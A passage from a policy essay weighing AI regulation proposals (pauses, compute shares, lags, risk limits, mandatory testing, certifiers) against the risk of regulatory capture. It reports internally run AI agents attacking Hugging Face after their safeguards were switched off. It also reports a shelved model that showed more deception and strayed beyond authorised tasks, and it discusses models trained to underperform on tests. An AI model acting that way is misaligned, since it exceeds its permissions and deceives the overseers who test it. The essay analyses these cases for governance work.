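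Limited access restricted what the investigation afterwards could find. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the first signs dated from May. The investigators learned a great deal about the agents, but they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient. She wants mandatory incident reports, power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

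The attack also shows how a strict law could increase the danger. Most proposals would require developers to measure dangerous abilities before release. To measure hacking ability properly, a developer has to switch off the safeguards that stop a model from hacking, as OpenAI had done. If a law required these tests of every developer, including some with weaker security than OpenAI's, more models would run without safeguards in environments that might not contain them.

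Suppose each test has a 1 in 200 chance of an escape (an invented figure). Twenty tests a year would give about a 10% chance of at least one escape, and a hundred tests about 39%. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting containment standards before requiring the tests. If they don't, part of the law's effect counts under m, even without regulatory capture.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI also voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

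Opponents of strict rules can fairly cite this case, because OpenAI disliked its own test results and gave up a release without being ordered to. If developers usually behave this way, the baseline risk is lower than pessimists think, and a licence would add little.

But OpenAI made the decision under unusual pressure. Bonta had already opened his investigation, and he served his subpoena two days after the news of the shelving. At some point after the attack, 15 states also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. We can't know whether OpenAI would have been as careful without that pressure. It also gave up little, since a replacement arrived within weeks. In the race models, companies cut safety when a delay could lose them the lead, and delaying one version by about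 a month probably couldn't have lost OpenAI the lead.

Supporters of strict rules can also cite how little was lost to the delay. A licensing office with the same test results and standard would presumably have refused the same model, and customers would have waited about as long for the next one. The loss from delay, d, is close to zero when a developer can fix a fault that quickly, but it would be much larger if nobody knew how to fix it.

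A regulator could have checked the models that OpenAI decided were good enough. Outsiders heard about the one that failed, but they have to take the company's word for the rest. Shelving a model also doesn't by itself keep a company from running it internally, which is how OpenAI was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

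## Which kinds of rule are hardest to capture

California let AI companies decide what to promise, and in June 2026 federal officials decided in private which models to hold back. Companies and politicians can influence decisions like these, and some proposals for stricter rules involve far more of them than others. A good rule should remove a lot of danger if it works (a large r in the formula) and be hard for anyone to bend to their own benefit or make ineffective, but few proposals do well on both counts.

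### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that once AI does AI research, its abilities might grow faster than people can understand or control. Because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not yet ask for a slowdown, only for the ability to carry one out.

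OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Some critics saw the letter as a bid for regulatory capture. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed it, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that all the signatories he knows are sincere (O'Callahan, 2026). He is probably right, but sincere employees can ask for a rule that their employers then help to write. The letter is too vague to favour any company.

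In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three state AI laws asked the companies to coordinate their pace. Such an agreement needs no regulator, but it could violate antitrust law.

### Four ways to set the pace

Within about a week of the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project worked out four ways in which the United States could slow its own companies:

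1. A temporary pause. Companies may use their computing power only to serve customers, so they have none left for training better models.
2. Minimum shares. At least 70% of a company's computing power goes to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. A lag. Companies may use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
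4. Risk limits. Independent assessors estimate how much existential risk each company's work carries, and the company has to stay below a maximum.

The group would begin with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, and move towards risk limits as the government got better at regulating. It would use either minimum shares or the lag along the way, but not both.

Companies could easily cheat on the safety research rule by passing off capability work as safety work, because most projects mix the two and a company knows far more about its projects than an auditor does. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of this research, with few exceptions, so that a company that cheated would pay the full cost of the work and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would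 make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a 5% share for safety research and raising it if the arrangement works.

The 70% share for customers also has a loophole. A customer colluding with the company could use the model to produce training data and send it back. The group would forbid companies to buy such data or to train on what customers do with their models, and auditors would have to check that they comply.

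To enforce the lag, auditors need to know a date, which is hard to dispute, and whether a model is doing AI research, which is easier to dispute. The rule also has an unusual political advantage. People who doubt that AI research is about to accelerate sharply give up little by agreeing to it, because it slows progress most if that acceleration happens.

The group thought risk limits would be the best of the four if the government ran them well. Fixed shares gain most of their extra time early, when models are weaker. The group would rather gain time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research. A risk limit also rewards companies for lowering their assessed risk in ways other than going slowly, such as choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow, or withdrawing a model they caught trying to shape its successor. A company with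 strong evidence of safety could go ahead. The group used this rule in its illustration of takeover risk falling from 75% to 40%.

A limit on estimated risk depends on the assessors' estimates, which companies and a hostile government would both try to influence. If the limit is 1% a month, a company can continue at an estimate of 0.8% but not at 1.2%, and nobody can prove whether the assessor reported an honest figure. Limits on computing power apply to every company equally, and an inspector who ignores a violation is easier to catch because the violation is on record.

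### Simple rules against better ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had already described this trade-off in the comments under Tabarrok's essay in 2024. He thought some proposals were strictly better than a pause and more likely to pass, but also more complicated and easier to corrupt. A plain pause appealed to him because it was "harder to get regulatory-captured than something more nuanced".

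How much this matters depends on how likely capture is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause removes 40% of the baseline risk, while risk limits remove 60% if the assessors stay honest and 10% if they don't. The risk limits remove more risk on average only if the assessors have more than a 60% chance of staying honest.

The example overstates the case for the pause, because a rule that is hard to bend may still be easy to repeal. A pause costs companies more than any other rule here, so they would fight hardest to prevent or end it. If there is a one in four chance that Congress scraps the pause before it does any good, its expected effect falls to 30%, and the risk limits need only a 40% chance of honest assessors to match it. People can also lobby over parts of the pause, such as who is exempt and when it ends. Bostrom listed an exemption for military work among the ways a pause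 could go wrong, and adding one would take a single line of the law.

Since August the AI Futures Project has moved towards simpler rules. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that fails, he thinks research should resume as slowly as the country can manage without losing its lead. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block capable models until their safety catches up. The group's shorter timelines may be part of the reason, since they leave less time to train assessors.

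Lifland also estimates how much delay some milder rules would cause:

- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use each new model for AI research, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
- A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has promised to try, would delay them by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up.
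- Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous abilities by two or three days.

These are medians from the group's model, with wide ranges around them. They show that a rule can have almost no effect even if everyone obeys it. Under Gan's standard assumption about safety research, four extra months of research would remove about 29% of the later danger, and two extra days about 0.5%.

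### Mandatory tests and the power to block

The most detailed proposal from a company is *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would examine the risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and publish their conclusions. The government would have some power to block or deter the release of a dangerous model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to aircraft certification, though aviation's record includes both decades of improving safety and the 737 MAX.

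The framework offers legislators several protections against a hostile administration. One would let the agency act only if a company hasn't completed the required reports, the evaluator wasn't qualified and independent or didn't get enough time and access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't act on its own view of the risk, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. But this would also move much of the power to the evaluators, so the industry would want to influence them rather than the agency.

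In its framework, Anthropic anticipated this problem and warned that companies would look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government license evaluators, rate them, and assign the best ones to companies at random. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund. But these safeguards were optional, and optional safeguards are the easiest part of a proposal to lose when someone turns it into law. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress later that year let companies pay their own evaluators and let evaluators certify themselves. Under the framework, Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, but the bill's override was much broader.

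In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from late November, Amodei (2026) went further than the framework. He now wants evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and a government that can block internal training and use as well as releases. That power would cover models like those that attacked Hugging Face. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His essay is a better proposal than the leaked bill, but it has not yet been turned into legal text, which is where the earlier proposal lost its protections.

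OpenAI's June proposal shows how someone could make a testing law ineffective without amending it, just by keeping the testing agency's budget small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate models before release. But it couldn't block them, and a company could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. If a small budget let CAISI test only 10 models a year and companies released 25, then 15 would go out without a finished test.

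Legislators could reverse the default, so that a company has to wait until the test is finished. Companies would then want a well-staffed agency, much as American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund faster reviews. But an underfunded agency would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, and an agency that depends on industry fees may become reluctant to annoy the industry.

### Private certifiers and rules for whole companies

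In his 2025 paper on private governance, Dean Ball would rather not have a central regulator, because he doubts that fixed government rules could keep up with the models. Under his plan, the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Amodei mentions a similar arrangement as one way to run mandatory tests.

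Several certifiers are harder to capture than a single agency, and a president can't easily turn them all against one company. But they need developers as customers, so they have a reason to be lenient. The plan is also weak on existential risk, because a reckless company can stay out, and protection from lawsuits is little incentive to join when the disaster would leave no courts to hear them. A compulsory version with strict oversight of the certifiers would reduce the risk more, but the overseer would then look a lot like the central regulator that Ball wanted to avoid.

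In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying rules to large AI developers as companies instead of to each model that passes a threshold. A company can retrain a model cheaply or call it a minor update, but it would struggle to hide $1 billion of research spending. Rules for a whole company can also cover its security and its internal use of AI, which most release-based proposals don't cover.

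A size threshold misses a small company that builds something dangerous at low cost. Anthropic's framework has the same gap because it covers only developers that exceed thresholds for both size and computing power. If a law covers only five or six companies, officials can easily single one out, and the companies can easily agree on what to ask for. Thresholds only determine which companies a law covers, so how much danger it removes depends on the duties it imposes.

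### Preparing now and deciding later

The Institute for Progress replied to the employees' letter on 6 August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) agree that companies are moving quickly towards automating AI research. They consider the danger plausible but poorly understood, and "pacing" too vague to support as it stands. They would define pacing in advance as an if-then rule. The government would name the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm, set a threshold for each, and encourage any company that crossed one to move staff and computing power from that work to safety research or to spreading the use of existing AI.

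The Institute for Progress sets five criteria for any policy, and two of them concern capture. A measure should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, and it should not create an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. The institute's 23 recommendations therefore do not include licensing. They do include technology for verifying what a data centre is doing and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, about as much as AI super PACs spent on 68 congressional seats. Better verification would help with treaties, and also with capture, because lobbyists would find it harder to influence an instrument reading than a regulator's opinion.

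The think tank also fears that, without preparation, frightened politicians may pass a crude law such as a ban on new data centres if something goes badly wrong. This is a good reply to people who oppose even preparatory work because they distrust government, since a badly informed government will probably regulate worse.

*Radical Optionality* (2026) similarly recommends building the state's capacity now and delaying strict rules. There is little to capture in the meantime, because officials have no approvals to grant. But the approach removes little danger by itself, and it relies on the government recognizing when strict rules are needed. That has become harder since August. The Institute for Progress cited a doubling of AI time horizons every seven months, a rate at which they would grow about threefold during a year of preparation. At METR's newer figure of 3.6 months, they would grow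 tenfold.

This table compares the proposals. The ratings are judgments, and a different design could change most of them.

| Rule | Danger it could remove if it works | How someone could bend or empty it | How exposed it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Large while it lasts | Exemptions, early repeal | Low once it has passed |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Medium to large | False customers, secrecy exceptions for safety research | Low to medium |
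| Lag on models used for AI research | Small at two weeks, larger at nine months | Disputes over what counts as AI research | Low to medium |
| Risk limits judged by assessors | Largest | Pressure on assessors from companies or government | High |
| Mandatory tests with power to block | Medium, or large if they cover internal use | Lenient evaluators, small budgets, a high burden of proof | Medium to high |
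| Voluntary private certification | Small | Companies choose the most lenient certifier | High |
| Rules for companies instead of models | Depends on the duties | Officials single out a company, or companies lobby together | Medium |
| Preparation now, strict rules later | Small until strict rules follow | The strict rules never come | Low |

Minimum shares and the lag have the best balance on these ratings. Both can slow the most dangerous work, and auditors can check most of the relevant facts against records. Legislators could combine them with company-based coverage and better-funded government testers.

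### Safeguards against capture

No AI regulator has existed long enough for anyone to test these safeguards on one. Other industries provide some evidence.

The best evidence is for changing who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had a second team check some readings. These changes cut such false reports by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

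The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. It also depended on a second team being able to measure the same chimney. Auditors of AI companies could recheck how much computing power went to customers, but nobody can recheck an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. So independent payment would probably help more with minimum shares than with risk limits. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the three companies disagree over it. The proposal would be stronger if someone other than the developer hired the evaluators.

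There is also some evidence for giving an agency its own experts, as in Cuéllar's study of public health agencies.

The evidence for limiting staff moves to industry is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the securities regulator who later left for private law firms had, if anything, enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers how good they were. A long ban could leave an AI agency without staff, because few people have the skills and most of them could earn far more at a company. A short cooling-off period for officials who make decisions about a particular company seems a reasonable compromise.

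Publishing the evidence makes a biased decision easier to spot. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had admitted to many more losses of control than it disclosed, which suggests that publication has to be compulsory. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators publish their concerns about a company, apart from confidential details. Some evidence has to stay secret, such as how to make a weapon, and companies can use the same exception to withhold embarrassing findings. A second evaluator with full access could check what a company has removed.

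Court review protects companies from an arbitrary government, but it can also keep a dangerous model available while the case goes on. Anthropic's framework mentions letting the agency block the model at once, with the block ending after a set period unless a court upholds it. The leaked bill made little use of this approach. If the period were 30 days, a mistaken order would cost a company a month of sales. That loss is modest if the danger is real, and the time limit restricts what a malicious official can do with a single order.

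Expiry dates protect against capture when a law benefits the industry, because the industry has to win the argument again every few years. But if the industry dislikes a law, an expiry date lets its lobbyists end the law just by preventing a vote to renew it. The interviews and the leaked draft suggest that AI companies mostly push for weaker rules, so an expiry date on a whole safety law would usually help them. Legislators could instead let the barriers to entry expire and keep the duties on security, testing and incident reports.

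Capability triggers reduce the harm done by acting on a danger that never appears, but they offer little protection against capture because the argument moves to whether a model has crossed the line. A company could train its model to do badly on the test, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the same tasks. The group also warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached one milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Legislators can make delay harder by naming several tests in advance and applying the strict rules when a model crosses the line on any one of them, though this would cause more false alarms.
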